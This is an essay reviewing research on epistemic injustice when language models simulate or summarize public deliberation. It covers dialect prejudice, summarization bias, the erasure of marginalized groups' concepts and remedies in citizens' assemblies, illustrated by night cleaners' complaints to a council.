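The only identities in this experiment were "self" and "peer", so it did not test whether agents treat some social groups worse than others. An agent that defers too readily to every peer treats all groups alike. An agent that deferred too much to men and too little to women might show no bias on average. Agents also do not always defer to peers, since the Korean personas found an argument less persuasive when it came from another participant. Hiding who is speaking cannot settle whether to trust a report of experience that nobody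 can check.

### Changing the speaker's gender or race

Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, came closer to testing for testimonial injustice. They wrote the agents' opening answers and arguments in advance, then changed only the gender or race assigned to the agent presenting them. In one task, agents with conflicting answers tried to agree on graduate-level science questions. In the other, one agent tried to change another's mind about a political, ethical or social claim. Li and colleagues called a persona trustworthy to the extent that an agent with no persona came to agree with it.

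Across three models from 2024 and early 2025, the most and least trusted personas differed by an average of 6.7 percentage points. The bias ran in the opposite direction from the jury's bias against Tom Robinson. When arguments came from a White persona, GPT-4o changed its answer 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less than for any other race. Men were the least trusted gender for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same task. Li and colleagues compare this pattern with the public's growing distrust of elites. Their experiment can't rule out that it is a side effect of training models not to disparage minorities.

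Agents also yielded more often to agents that shared their persona. Li and colleagues did not test occupations, but if the same pattern held there, an agent representing the only cleaner among office workers would find it harder to persuade the others, regardless of how much credence the models gave cleaners in general.

In the science task, each persona presented correct answers as often as incorrect ones, so accuracy could not justify any difference in trust. But a persona's identity gave it no special knowledge of a chemistry question, and Li and colleagues removed claims about gender and race from the persuasion task. Neither task resembles testimony from personal experience, such as a woman telling a meeting what her supervisor did to her.

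Other simulations are closer to that situation but change more than the speaker. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had agents with detailed personas argue about 131 everyday moral conflicts. Ideology and personality influenced the results most. But each agent wrote its own arguments, so a persona that persuaded more often may simply have argued better.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, asked 20 models to play jurors of varied backgrounds in 500 invented criminal cases. The jurors were generally harsher towards defendants with backgrounds opposite to their own. Letting the defendant make a statement left most verdicts unchanged, but with 15 of the models it made the average verdict more severe. Robinson's truthful answer about pitying Mayella similarly hurt his case. But Wu's defendants differed in both their statements and their backgrounds,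 so the results don't show whether jurors would have believed the same words from someone else.

No published experiment seems to have put the same first-hand report into a simulated public meeting, varied the speaker's class, race, disability or dialect, and measured both how far the other agents believed the report and what the group decided. To show a credibility deficit, experimenters would also need to know how reliable the speakers were. The cleaners' reports about the bus would suit such a test because someone can check when the bus left.

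### Whose comments survive a summary

A summary can underrepresent what a speaker says without rejecting any of it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examines how well 18 models summarized Americans' written opinions. For two questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, 1,000 participants each gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most Americans'. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each opinion.

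Every summarizer captured the self-described minority's opinions less well than everyone else's. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When software picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the result. The scoring model's scores matched human ratings only moderately.

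"Minority" here means people with an uncommon opinion, or who believe they have one, and the two groups hardly overlapped. Neither is a social group. Omitting a rare opinion isn't always unfair, and a low score doesn't show whether it was. A summary for a council could safely omit that one unusual contributor used AI to help ferment kombucha. But the software might rate a comment that the last bus leaves early as equally unusual, and the council would need to know that.

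Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, examined which speakers lose out when debates are summarized, as well as what content is lost. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and they compared the result with the original speech. This method detects when a summary attributes one member's view to another, which a comparison with the debate as a whole can miss.

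Most of the models were worst at representing people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and two small models often left them out completely. GPT-5 showed the smallest effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference, but summarizing each speech separately and then combining the summaries by theme reduced the effect.

Speakers of languages with less online text also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that those translations, which often pass through a third language, may already have lost some of the original meaning. Their measure of similarity may also work less well in these languages. Left-of-centre parties fared better than others, mainly because the summaries included more of what they said.

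A cleaner who speaks in the middle of a long meeting could therefore be left out of the minutes for a reason unrelated to her job. But if the chair always calls on cleaners in the middle, the bias about speaking order also puts cleaners at a disadvantage.

Some people's views can also be left out if an official asks a model what the public would say before there are any comments to summarize. *DOCKET* (2026), which draws on 42.3 million comments on proposed American federal rules, compares models' answers to that question with real comments. The models mostly repeated points that governments and industry had made, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Giving the models personas did not change this.

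### Judging people by how they write

Psychologists have long studied prejudice about speech by playing listeners the same message in different dialects and asking what they think of the speaker. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this matched-guise method to language models, using tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) recounts that most of the models tested associated the African American English versions with worse traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the researchers named the speakers' race instead, the models' associations were more favourable. Training on human feedback widened this difference because it improved what models said about Black people but left the dialect prejudice in place.

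Newer tests still find the prejudice. Abdullah and Orji gave ten downloadable models 260 statements, each in four varieties of English, and asked them to assess the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. They then measured how likely each model was to continue with adjectives such as "reliable" or "risky". All ten models favoured negative adjectives more for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than for standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst.

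Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than American English when the speaker was applying to be a tenant but worse as the relationship became closer. Since both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, the models seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to who speaks it. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and they may not match how Nigerians write, even though two native speakers checked them.

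Language models can disadvantage speakers of a dialect more when ranking people than when rating them one at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The disadvantage of African American English grew when the models saw both versions together, although other Llama models did not consistently show this increase. Naming the dialect increased the disadvantage further, unlike naming the speaker's race in the 2024 study. A council that asks a model to rank residents' comments by merit is asking for this kind of comparison.

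None of these experiments tested whether the model accepted the speaker's claims as true. A model that rates a cleaner's writing as less intelligent might still accept her claim that her bus left early. But people use these traits to judge credibility, and institutions have distorted testimony in this dialect before. Abdullah and Orji cite research showing that official court transcribers misrecorded African American speakers often enough to alter the legal record.

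A simulated meeting may hide the problem by changing how people write. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), when the preceding text was "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". An agent that speaks for a resident may therefore translate her words into standard English. That could spare her the other agents' prejudice about her dialect, but they would no longer be reading her words. For the same reason, a test using only labelled personas, like Li and colleagues' experiment, could find no prejudice against Black speakers in a model that would mark down a real Black resident's comment.

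*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that models reviewing scientific papers also favoured authors from high-status institutions, senior researchers and people with long publication records. The effects of gender were less consistent. Sometimes the final ratings looked neutral but the underlying probabilities appeared biased. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 economics papers in which models rated the same papers higher when they carried the names of leading male authors and elite institutions. It also cites research in which GPT models recommended rejecting Black mortgage applicants more often than others with identical applications.

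An average can hide such effects. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tests whether recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score a document differently depending on which model or person is named as its author. For Anthropic's Sonnet, preferences that held across documents made up 19% of the bias, compared with 57% and 62% for the other two models tested. The rest depended on the document. The labels don't name social groups, but a test for racial or gender bias that reported only averages could miss the same kind of variation.

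### Four forms of injustice in generative AI

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, offer a broader account of how systems that produce text and images can wrong people as knowers. They call it generative algorithmic epistemic injustice and divide it into four forms:

- Amplified testimonial injustice: a model repeats prejudiced accounts from its training data, and people believe it over those whom the accounts discredit. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 wrote up 80 of 100 false narratives on request, including one that called the grieving parents of school-shooting victims paid actors.
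- Manipulative testimonial injustice: people deliberately use a model to discredit others. Users of the website 4chan circulated instructions for making racist pictures with Microsoft's image generator.
- Hermeneutical ignorance: a model lacks the understanding to represent people's experience properly. An image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors of past centuries the broad grins of modern American selfies.
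- Hermeneutical access injustice: a model gives people unequal access to information. GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on Kurdish targets when asked in Turkish than when asked in a Kurdish language.

The amplified form requires both that the model repeat a prejudice and that its audience give it more credibility than it deserves. If a simulation concludes that the night bus runs on time, the cleaners suffer this injustice only when the council trusts the simulation over them. The manipulative form extends Fricker's concept, as Kay and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers deliberate deception like Ripley's.

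Two newer papers provide evidence for the access form. *Same question, different history* (2026) reports on 75,896 answers from eleven models about who deserves credit for disputed achievements. Only 4.6% of the answers left out every rival claimant, but the language of the question affected which claim the models put forward. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave different answers depending on the user's ethnicity and gender, including to questions about medicine and eligibility for government benefits.

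The evidence on disability is thinner. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports that mentioning a disability changed what models assumed about the person asking. For example, they became more likely to guess that the person was a woman. These studies concern what a model tells people or assumes about them, so they don't show whether it would give less credence to a disabled person's testimony.

### Can a system without beliefs commit testimonial injustice?

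Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, and she considers a bad emotional investment part of prejudice. A language model might keep associating a dialect with stupidity whatever evidence it receives, but it is much harder to say that it has such an investment. On her definition, then, a model that marks down a cleaner's comment probably commits no testimonial injustice.

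This cleaner's word has counted for less because of who she is, although no prejudiced person has heard it. The prejudice may belong to the people whose writing trained the model, with the model only passing it on, but those people never heard her, so they did not disbelieve her. The council staff who read the ranking may have no prejudice and may never see her comment.

In *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that models hold no beliefs but can still produce judgements that function as if they were based on a biased assumption. To detect such assumptions, they showed models prejudiced statements and asked what kind of person would accept or reject them. The right answer was "unknown", because the text didn't describe anyone. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes answered that members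 of the insulted group would accept the insult. A council that used a model to find prejudice in its meetings could therefore receive a report that itself relied on prejudice.

Another approach locates the wrong in the procedure, as Elizabeth Anderson does with institutions. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) defines a speaker's deficit as the difference between her reliability and the credibility the system gives her. If the cleaners are right 90% of the time and the system treats them as right 60% of the time, the deficit is 0.3, whether or not anything in the system resembles a belief. One drawback is that the formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a manager who is right 90% of the time and treated as right 99% of the time also has a "deficit" of 0.09.

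The measure also can't establish an injustice by itself. If a summary neglects a speaker because she spoke in the middle of a debate, she receives less than she deserves, but so did Fricker's medical ethicist, who was merely unlucky. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that testimonial injustice is a wrong in how people treat one another as knowers, and they count a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and follows identity prejudice. Their account therefore still needs something that functions as prejudice.

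A comparison could show whether a procedure has treated a speaker unfairly because of her identity. It has if the same words would have received more weight from an equally reliable speaker without the marks of her social group. The matched-guise experiments make a similar comparison, though they measure the traits attributed to speakers rather than whether speakers are believed. This test seems a reasonable extension of Fricker's idea to systems that have no motives, but it gives up her emphasis on the hearer's ethical failing. Anyone who adopts it must blame someone else, such as the official who used the system without testing it.

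Dotson's account doesn't depend on motives or blame, so it needs less adjustment. A model that predictably misunderstands a dialect could commit epistemic violence in her sense, if a model can count as an audience.

All of these accounts also require a speaker who can be wronged. When simulated residents ignore the "cleaner" agent, they aren't ignoring a knower, because the agent has no experience of waiting for a bus. A real cleaner has a complaint if the agent was presenting her own testimony, or if the council acts as though she had been heard at the simulated meeting.

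## Can language models supply or erase the concepts of marginalized groups?

A council could give a cleaner's comment all the credibility it deserves and still miss her point, if neither its staff nor their language model has a concept that fits it. Suppose the cleaners miss the last bus and sit in the staff room until the first one in the morning. They call this time "the dead hours" among themselves. The job keeps them there, but nobody pays them and they can do nothing useful with the time. The council recognizes only working hours and free time, so it counts the wait as free time and sees a problem with the bus timetable. The cleaners' concept instead raises the question of whether their employer owes them anything.

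### Unrecorded, rare and overridden concepts

How much a model can do with the concept of the dead hours depends on how much people have written about it. If nobody has written the phrase down, more training on existing text won't supply it. A persona prompt won't either, because nothing in the model's training text about cleaners would lead it to mention the dead hours. Whole communities are in this position. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) points out that AI systems leave out peoples with strong oral traditions, even those with many speakers, because nobody has digitized their languages.

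The gap may also be hard to notice, because a model without the right concept can answer fluently with the wrong one. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials setting manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through ancient rules for ritual jade. The explanations were completely wrong, though their grammar was flawless. A model that took "the dead hours" to mean a quiet time for shops could mislead the council with an equally fluent answer.

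However, someone who has the concept can explain it to the model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers showed it example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave it a hundred attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, always with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One example program encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with model size, so today's leading models, which are far larger, should manage much more. A cleaner who defines the dead hours in her comment and describes two or three of them therefore gives the model examples to learn from. But this requires that she has already formed the concept and that somebody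 asks her.

Now suppose that a cleaners' union used the phrase in a few old newsletters that ended up in the training text. The model might be able to define it on request but would seldom bring it up. Such sources can make up a very small share of a historical collection. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% came from books digitized from Harvard's library. Only 0.07% came from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which preserve the speech of many people who never published anything.

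Adding more of the union's writing to the training data, or giving the model extra training on it, would make the concept less rare. A prompt that mentions the union might also bring out the phrase, but prompts have limits. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a current model samples of prose from an earlier period and found that its output still didn't match the period's style. Output from a model further trained on such prose fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that a model may need to learn from period text from the start. They tested style, however, and a concept that can be defined in a sentence may be easier to prompt for.

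Later stages of training can also narrow the range of concepts a model uses. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) simulated populations and compared the variation within each individual with the variation across the whole group, because a population can look diverse when every member alternates between the same few answers. None of the models matched human diversity, and those aligned through feedback on their answers generally showed less of it than those trained only to follow instructions. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, but the flattened opinions of the 2026 Korean personas suggest that newer ones may have a similar problem.

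In the remaining case, the dead hours have become the subject of a national campaign and thousands of articles, so any good model can explain them. But when a cleaner writes that she "waited until five for the bus", a model may still file her comment under transport, because most people who write about waiting for buses are writing about transport. More text about the campaign might not change that. An official could ask the model to look for dead hours in the comments, and it would probably find them, but he can only ask if he already knows about them.

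In the bachelor's thesis *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Zhang (2025) looked for this kind of overriding in accounts of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Zhang compared first-person accounts written by GPT-4o under six personas with Reddit posts from people who have the condition. One of four recurring faults was "one-way definition", in which an official medical description replaces the person's own experience. Zhang had also planned to look for experiences without a name, but this is not one of the four faults, which makes sense because ADHD is so widely written about. The evidence is modest, since a single reader compared the texts using categories mostly taken from existing theory.

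### The argument for erasure

If a model keeps overriding a concept, the people who hold it might eventually lose it. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls this generative hermeneutical erasure. His main example is *ntoro*, a word the Akan people of Ghana use for a spiritual inheritance that passes from a father to his children.

Mollema starts from Wittgenstein's remark that people must hold some things fixed in order to question others, as a door needs hinges to turn. For an Akan family, *ntoro* might be fixed in this way when they discuss a son's behavior. A model trained mostly on Western text will explain his behavior in terms of genes and upbringing, in a tone that suggests the explanation is culturally neutral. As people rely more on such models for search and tutoring, they use the local concept less, until it no longer helps them make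 sense of anything. The community would then be unable to express something it once could.

Mollema calls this "epistemicide", a term from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. He thinks colonialism prepared the way for it, and cites the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu on how imposed languages displaced inherited concepts. Kay and colleagues use "hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model misrepresents a group. Mollema makes the stronger claim that the group's own thinking changes.

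One objection is that cultures share a great deal, such as refueling when the gauge points to "E" or taking an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that a model will reinforce whatever cultures share because it is so common in the training text, and that people stand to lose what differs between cultures.

His evidence covers only the early steps of the argument. On 7 July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including one about how fatherhood shapes children, and none of the answers mentioned *ntoro* or three other Akan concepts. He also cites Atari and colleagues' finding that GPT's values and style of thinking most resemble those of people in a cluster of rich Western countries. Given the words "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", for example, people in those countries tend to pair the two foods, while people elsewhere more often pair the bread with the oven that bakes it. ChatGPT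 mostly gives the first kind of answer.

These findings support the claim that models use Western concepts by default. But Mollema's questions, as printed, are in English and don't indicate that an Akan person is asking, and he accepts that a model shouldn't give everyone Akan answers. He also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is, but this looks like deliberate censorship, which is different from neglecting whatever is statistically rare.

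Erasure is a plausible prediction, but none of this shows that anyone in Ghana has stopped using *ntoro*. Mollema describes a gradual process, so the lack of such evidence so far does little to undermine his claim. To test it, researchers would have to follow people who use chatbots heavily and similar people who don't, probably for years. They would also have to find out what the chatbots replaced. If a student used to consult English textbooks that never mentioned *ntoro*, a chatbot that can explain it on request might even slow the loss.

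### Epistemic friction

People may also fail to develop a concept because nothing makes them notice that they need one. The philosopher José Medina uses the term epistemic friction for the resistance people meet when their view of the world collides with someone else's, which can expose gaps in either view. Marginalized people meet this friction constantly, since they have to know the dominant view as well as their own. *Pressing Matters* (Ramsoomair, 2025) argues that language models reduce it for everyone.

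Ramsoomair thinks misunderstandings are useful. When a cleaner mentions "the dead hours" to a puzzled clerk, he asks what she means and learns something. A model in the clerk's place may supply a plausible reading and carry on. Ramsoomair mentions a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. A human translator would probably have questioned such a greeting. She adds that people who edit their writing with a model may lose their own way of putting things, and that people who accept its single confident answer never see the websites that disagree.

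Ramsoomair considers the objection that the technology is young and that better data and training will fix this problem. She grants that models may learn to imitate individual voices. Michael Bommer, for example, who was dying of cancer, recorded 300 sentences and 150 stories so that a chatbot could keep talking to his family the way he did. But she thinks that noticing a gap requires feeling that a description doesn't fit one's experience, and that a model has no experience to compare it with.

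This argument shows at most that a model can't feel friction, and a model could still cause friction between people. The council could instruct its model to list every phrase it couldn't interpret confidently and send each one back to its author with a question. The cleaner would then notice the friction instead of the model. This would work less well when the model confidently misreads ordinary words, as it might with "the dead hours", because it wouldn't list them. Ramsoomair's argument is conceptual, and she reports no experiment on how often models or people ask for clarification. The rate for models probably varies a good deal between products.

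### Polis and "illusions of consensus"

The online platform Polis deliberately prevents participants from replying to each other, to reduce friction. They write comments of up to 140 characters, and others can agree, disagree or pass. The software records these votes as 1, −1 and 0, groups people who vote alike, and picks out the comments with the most support in each group as the consensus. If a cleaner writes "Pay us for the dead hours", anyone who doesn't understand can't ask her what she means and will probably pass.

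In *Computing consensus* (2026), the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor examines how the developers of Polis, the American Computational Democracy Project, describe their work. She used their public interviews, talks and papers, along with press coverage and published data from Polis discussions. Nobody at the project answered her messages. She also corresponded with Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His group tried Polis once and gave it up, partly because he could see no connection between the statements it presented as a consensus. Connor therefore has more evidence about the developers' ideas than about what most participants think of Polis.

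Connor mainly argues that the developers have changed what consensus means. For Habermas, people create consensus by arguing with one another, whereas the developers treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that a machine only has to find. She argues that language models would go further and produce "illusions of consensus", statements so general that a group appears to agree on them although nobody could act on them.

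Her best evidence is an experiment that the developers ran with Anthropic's model Claude and reported in 2023. They used comments from a 2018 Polis discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to make the area a better place to live. Claude sorted the comments into topics, summarized them, and used the summaries to write six new comments "likely to get consensus". One ended, "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." The others favoured things like better infrastructure, access to healthcare and appreciation of diversity.

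The residents' most popular comments were much more pointed than Claude's statements. They agreed, by 143 votes to 4, that citizens needed more say in development because too many developers who stood to profit were "calling the shots". They also wanted officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it, by 509 to 23, and complained about cable prices and the traffic on Scottsville Road. Claude left out the dispute with the developers and often called on a collective "we" to act, while the residents mostly expected local government to act.

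Defenders of such tools have several answers. The residents never saw Claude's statements, as Connor acknowledges, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted them. All six came from one prompt, based on a summary that listed topics such as traffic without saying what people had agreed about them. A model working directly from the comments might have kept the mention of developers. The comparison is also uneven, because the residents' top ten were chosen by vote from 896 comments, while nobody voted on Claude's six. The project insists that models shouldn't replace participants, and it imagined people voting on the generated comments like any others.

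The complaint about developers also emerged in ordinary Polis, without a language model. One resident wrote it, nobody reworded it, and 143 people endorsed it. Connor's evidence therefore counts more against letting a model write the consensus than against collecting votes on what people have written. The defenders plan to have people vote on the generated comments, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since hardly anyone would vote against calls for compromise and understanding.

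### Carrying concepts between groups

On the other side, people who need the same concept often don't know about one another. In 1976, for example, rape crisis centres were getting calls about assaults at work, but hardly anyone had connected them. A concept may also exist without reaching the people it would help. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, distinguishes forming concepts from gaining access to them and applying them to one's own life. Social media can help people find these concepts, but it can also hide them.

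A language model might be very good at giving people access to concepts that others already have. Its training text can include the writing of nurses, security guards and hotel staff who have never met a night cleaner. If she describes her wait, she could learn from the model that workers elsewhere have a name for it and how they argued about it with their employers. She only has to describe what happened, whereas a search engine works best for someone who already knows the name. She can ask in her own language, at three in the morning, without telling anybody she knows. That could matter to someone like Kate Harps, who thought there was something wrong with her until she heard other women speak.

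The model could help the official too. He can ask it as often as he likes what the dead hours are and why anyone objects to them, so the cleaners don't have to explain them to every new member of staff. An official who prefers not to know won't ask. But many people are ignorant only because nobody around them uses the concept, and for them an explanation may be enough.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can carry an outlook between people who can't talk to each other. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people to interact with either talkie, a model trained on pre-1931 text, or GPT-5.5, aiming to weaken the common illusion that people used to be more moral than they are now. After some free conversation, participants predicted whether their model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither, and for what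 reasons. Those who had talkie moved further from the illusion and reported more reflection than those who had GPT-5.5. This looks like epistemic friction produced by a machine.

The experiment doesn't show that participants learned what people in 1930 thought. Talkie reflects what got into print, and Yakura and colleagues accept that it differs from GPT-5.5 in more than the date of its training data, so those other differences may explain part of the effect. A model can also reproduce an outlook preserved in millions of printed pages much more easily than one that survives in a few newsletters.

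### Proposing new concepts

A model might even propose a concept that no group has formed. It could sort thousands of comments in hundreds of ways, find similarities that nobody had thought to check for, and suggest names for them. The people concerned could then say whether a suggestion fitted their experience. Mollema notes that Kay and colleagues also see some promise in using generative AI to create new resources for interpretation.

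A fair test of this requires a model whose training text can't have contained the concept. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether models trained on old text can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. Researchers could test social concepts the same way, by training a model on text from before 1975, giving it the accounts of women who had left their jobs, and checking whether it grouped the right ones together and identified what they had in common. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Talkie's results with Python are encouraging but inconclusive, because the examples in the prompt already contained the new idea.

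It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a language model meant to reflect an earlier period. Talkie contains information about the United Nations, founded in 1945, because some later text got into its training data. Teaching a model to converse can also reintroduce modern ideas, since developers usually rely on modern examples. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their 1913 model on answers built almost entirely from the words of the old documents.

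Telling a current model to play someone from the past doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later times, as Yakura and colleagues point out. In a simulated Ithaca of 1974, a secretary might complain of "sexual harassment" a year before anyone coined the phrase. That would be a mistake if the simulation is meant to estimate what the real residents would have agreed on under fair rules, but it could be an improvement if the aim is to estimate what they would have agreed on with fair concepts.

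Even if a model gave the cleaners the right words to make themselves understood at the next council meeting, they would still be hermeneutically marginalized, because they would have had no part in choosing those words. The choice can matter in practice, as it did when the campaigners of the 1970s disagreed about what harassment was. If the council adopted a model's phrase "unpaid waiting time", the cleaners might get an hour's wages instead of the bus they wanted.

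## What reduces these injustices in real and simulated deliberation?

The cleaners would have helped choose the phrase if the council had asked them before it asked the model. Iris Marion Young distinguishes external exclusion, which keeps people out of the meeting, from internal exclusion, in which others in the room ignore, dismiss or patronize them. Choosing participants by lot helps with external exclusion but does little about internal exclusion.

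### Who gets into the room

People choose for themselves whether to speak at ordinary public meetings. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compares people who spoke at American local government meetings with registered voters who didn't. Older people, Democrats and White residents were significantly more likely to speak. Women were less likely to speak, even after controlling for place and time. The paper also cites a study by Einstein, Palmer and Glick of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston, where speakers were on average eight years older than voters overall and more often male.

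A mini-public can match the population on traits like these. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), at least 40 citizens' assemblies have used one algorithm designed to select panels fairly, although people still commonly drop out. A small group can easily have no one on the panel. If 100 of a town's 50,000 adults clean offices at night, a panel of 30 drawn purely at random has a 94% chance of including none of them. To include them, the council would have to invite some cleaners deliberately and hold the sessions when they are awake.

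### The agenda, the experts and the stories

Organizers usually set a mini-public's agenda and choose its experts. Nicole Curato and colleagues found that only 13% of 120 European mini-publics since 2000 had an open agenda. If the council asks a panel how to improve the night timetable, a cleaner who brings up the dead hours is off the subject, and the chair may politely move on. The council could let cleaners help write the question and leave time for topics nobody planned.

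It could also look for experts in unions and campaigns, not only in universities and bus companies. An expert who explains the dead hours gives the concept some authority. But if the cleaners can explain it themselves, bringing in someone else to do it suggests that they can't. An outside expert is more useful to someone in Kate Harps's position, who has no concept yet for what is happening to her.

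Young also wanted deliberation to make room for stories, because a rule that favours general arguments suits people who have practised making them. A cleaner who describes one night in the staff room tells the panel something that a debate about timetables would leave out. But listeners may miss the general problem in one person's experience, or take her emotion as confirming a stereotype, such as the hysterical woman. It may help to ask whether the same thing has happened to anyone else, which is roughly how Farley's students discovered what they had in common. *From Clicks to Consensus* describes another useful practice, in which members exchange experiences and opinions before the organizers tell them they will have to reach a decision.

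### Who speaks and who has influence

A cleaner on the panel may still say very little. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested how a group's mix of men and women combines with its decision rule to affect who speaks and who has authority. As the Social Science Research Council's *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups* explains, the researchers randomly assigned people at two American sites to groups of five. They told some groups to decide by majority and others to decide unanimously. BuzzFeed's *Study Reveals What Makes Women Speak Up in Groups* gives these differences in talking time:

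| Group of five | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | Each man nearly 9% more | Each man just under 3% more |
| Two women | Each man about 6% more | – |
| Four women | Each woman about 2% more | The man 11% more |

The figures seem to be percentages of the group's total talking time. If so, a lone woman under majority rule spoke for about 13% of that time and each man for about 22%. Requiring unanimity helped whoever was in the minority, including a lone man, presumably because the others needed that person's consent.

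The decision rule also affected influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when women were few and the majority decided, they received a negative balance of interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential. Under unanimity, or when women were many, the balance was positive. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, these differences are good evidence that composition and decision rule matter. Cohen's ideal falls back on a vote, and in a real group, expecting a vote may lead members to listen less to an outnumbered speaker even before they vote.

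A group that must decide unanimously, though, may settle for an appeal to courtesy. Women also do not always speak less than men. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) cites a forum where men and women spoke about equally. It also cites a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll in which the least educated participants were the least skilled at deliberating, although the most sophisticated speakers still listened to others respectfully.

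Facilitators can correct some imbalances, though they can't make people listen. Enforcing turns protects everyone's right to speak, but a facilitator who returns to neglected points might have noticed Lina's suggestion about page forty-five. A more active facilitator could explain the dead hours to the panel, but participants might feel steered, and the facilitator may have prejudices of his own.

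In *Multiple Infra-Mini-Publics?*, Poama, Wagenaar and Bloks propose dividing a mini-public into smaller groups that discuss the same question separately before everyone ranks the options and decides. If the cleaners met first among themselves, they could agree on a name for their wait before having to defend it, as the women in Ithaca did. But if the organizers spread the cleaners evenly across the groups for the sake of balance, each of them would be outnumbered again.

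### When people's wants don't match their values

A speaker who is believed by everyone and has all the words she needs may still ask for something that doesn't fit what she cares about. *Expressive Epistemic Injustice* (2024) uses its title phrase for cases where social forces systematically keep people's values and beliefs from showing in what they say they want. For example, a resident might care a great deal about low-paid workers and hardly at all about a small tax rise, but tell a pollster, after months of leaflets about "ghost buses", that the council should scrap the night bus. A model trained on such answers would copy the mismatch between people's values and their stated preferences.

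In *Chronic epistemic injustice*, an earlier conference paper on the same idea, Dryzek and Niemeyer report some mismatch in every case they examined. The people who suffered it most were likely to be disadvantaged in other ways, which is partly why Dryzek and Niemeyer call it an injustice. *Expressive Epistemic Injustice* attributes the mismatch to a public debate full of symbolic manipulation by relatively powerful people. On Fricker's narrower view, this may not count as an injustice, just as Ripley's manipulation did not. But a council that takes the resident's answer at face value will still misunderstand what matters to her.

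Dryzek and Niemeyer also helped develop a related measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which works like the test Flechtner applied to groups of agents. Participants sort 20 to 40 statements about an issue by how much they agree with them, then rank a few policies. A group scores high if members who agree more with each other about the statements also agree more about the policies. Because the score compares members with each other, it is only indirect evidence of whether any one person's wants fit her values.

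One group, a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, considered whether to pave, maintain or close a road through the Daintree rainforest. Before they met, the jurors agreed on many of the considerations but not on what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. The jury's score began at −0.07, close to what random answers would give, and rose to 0.49.

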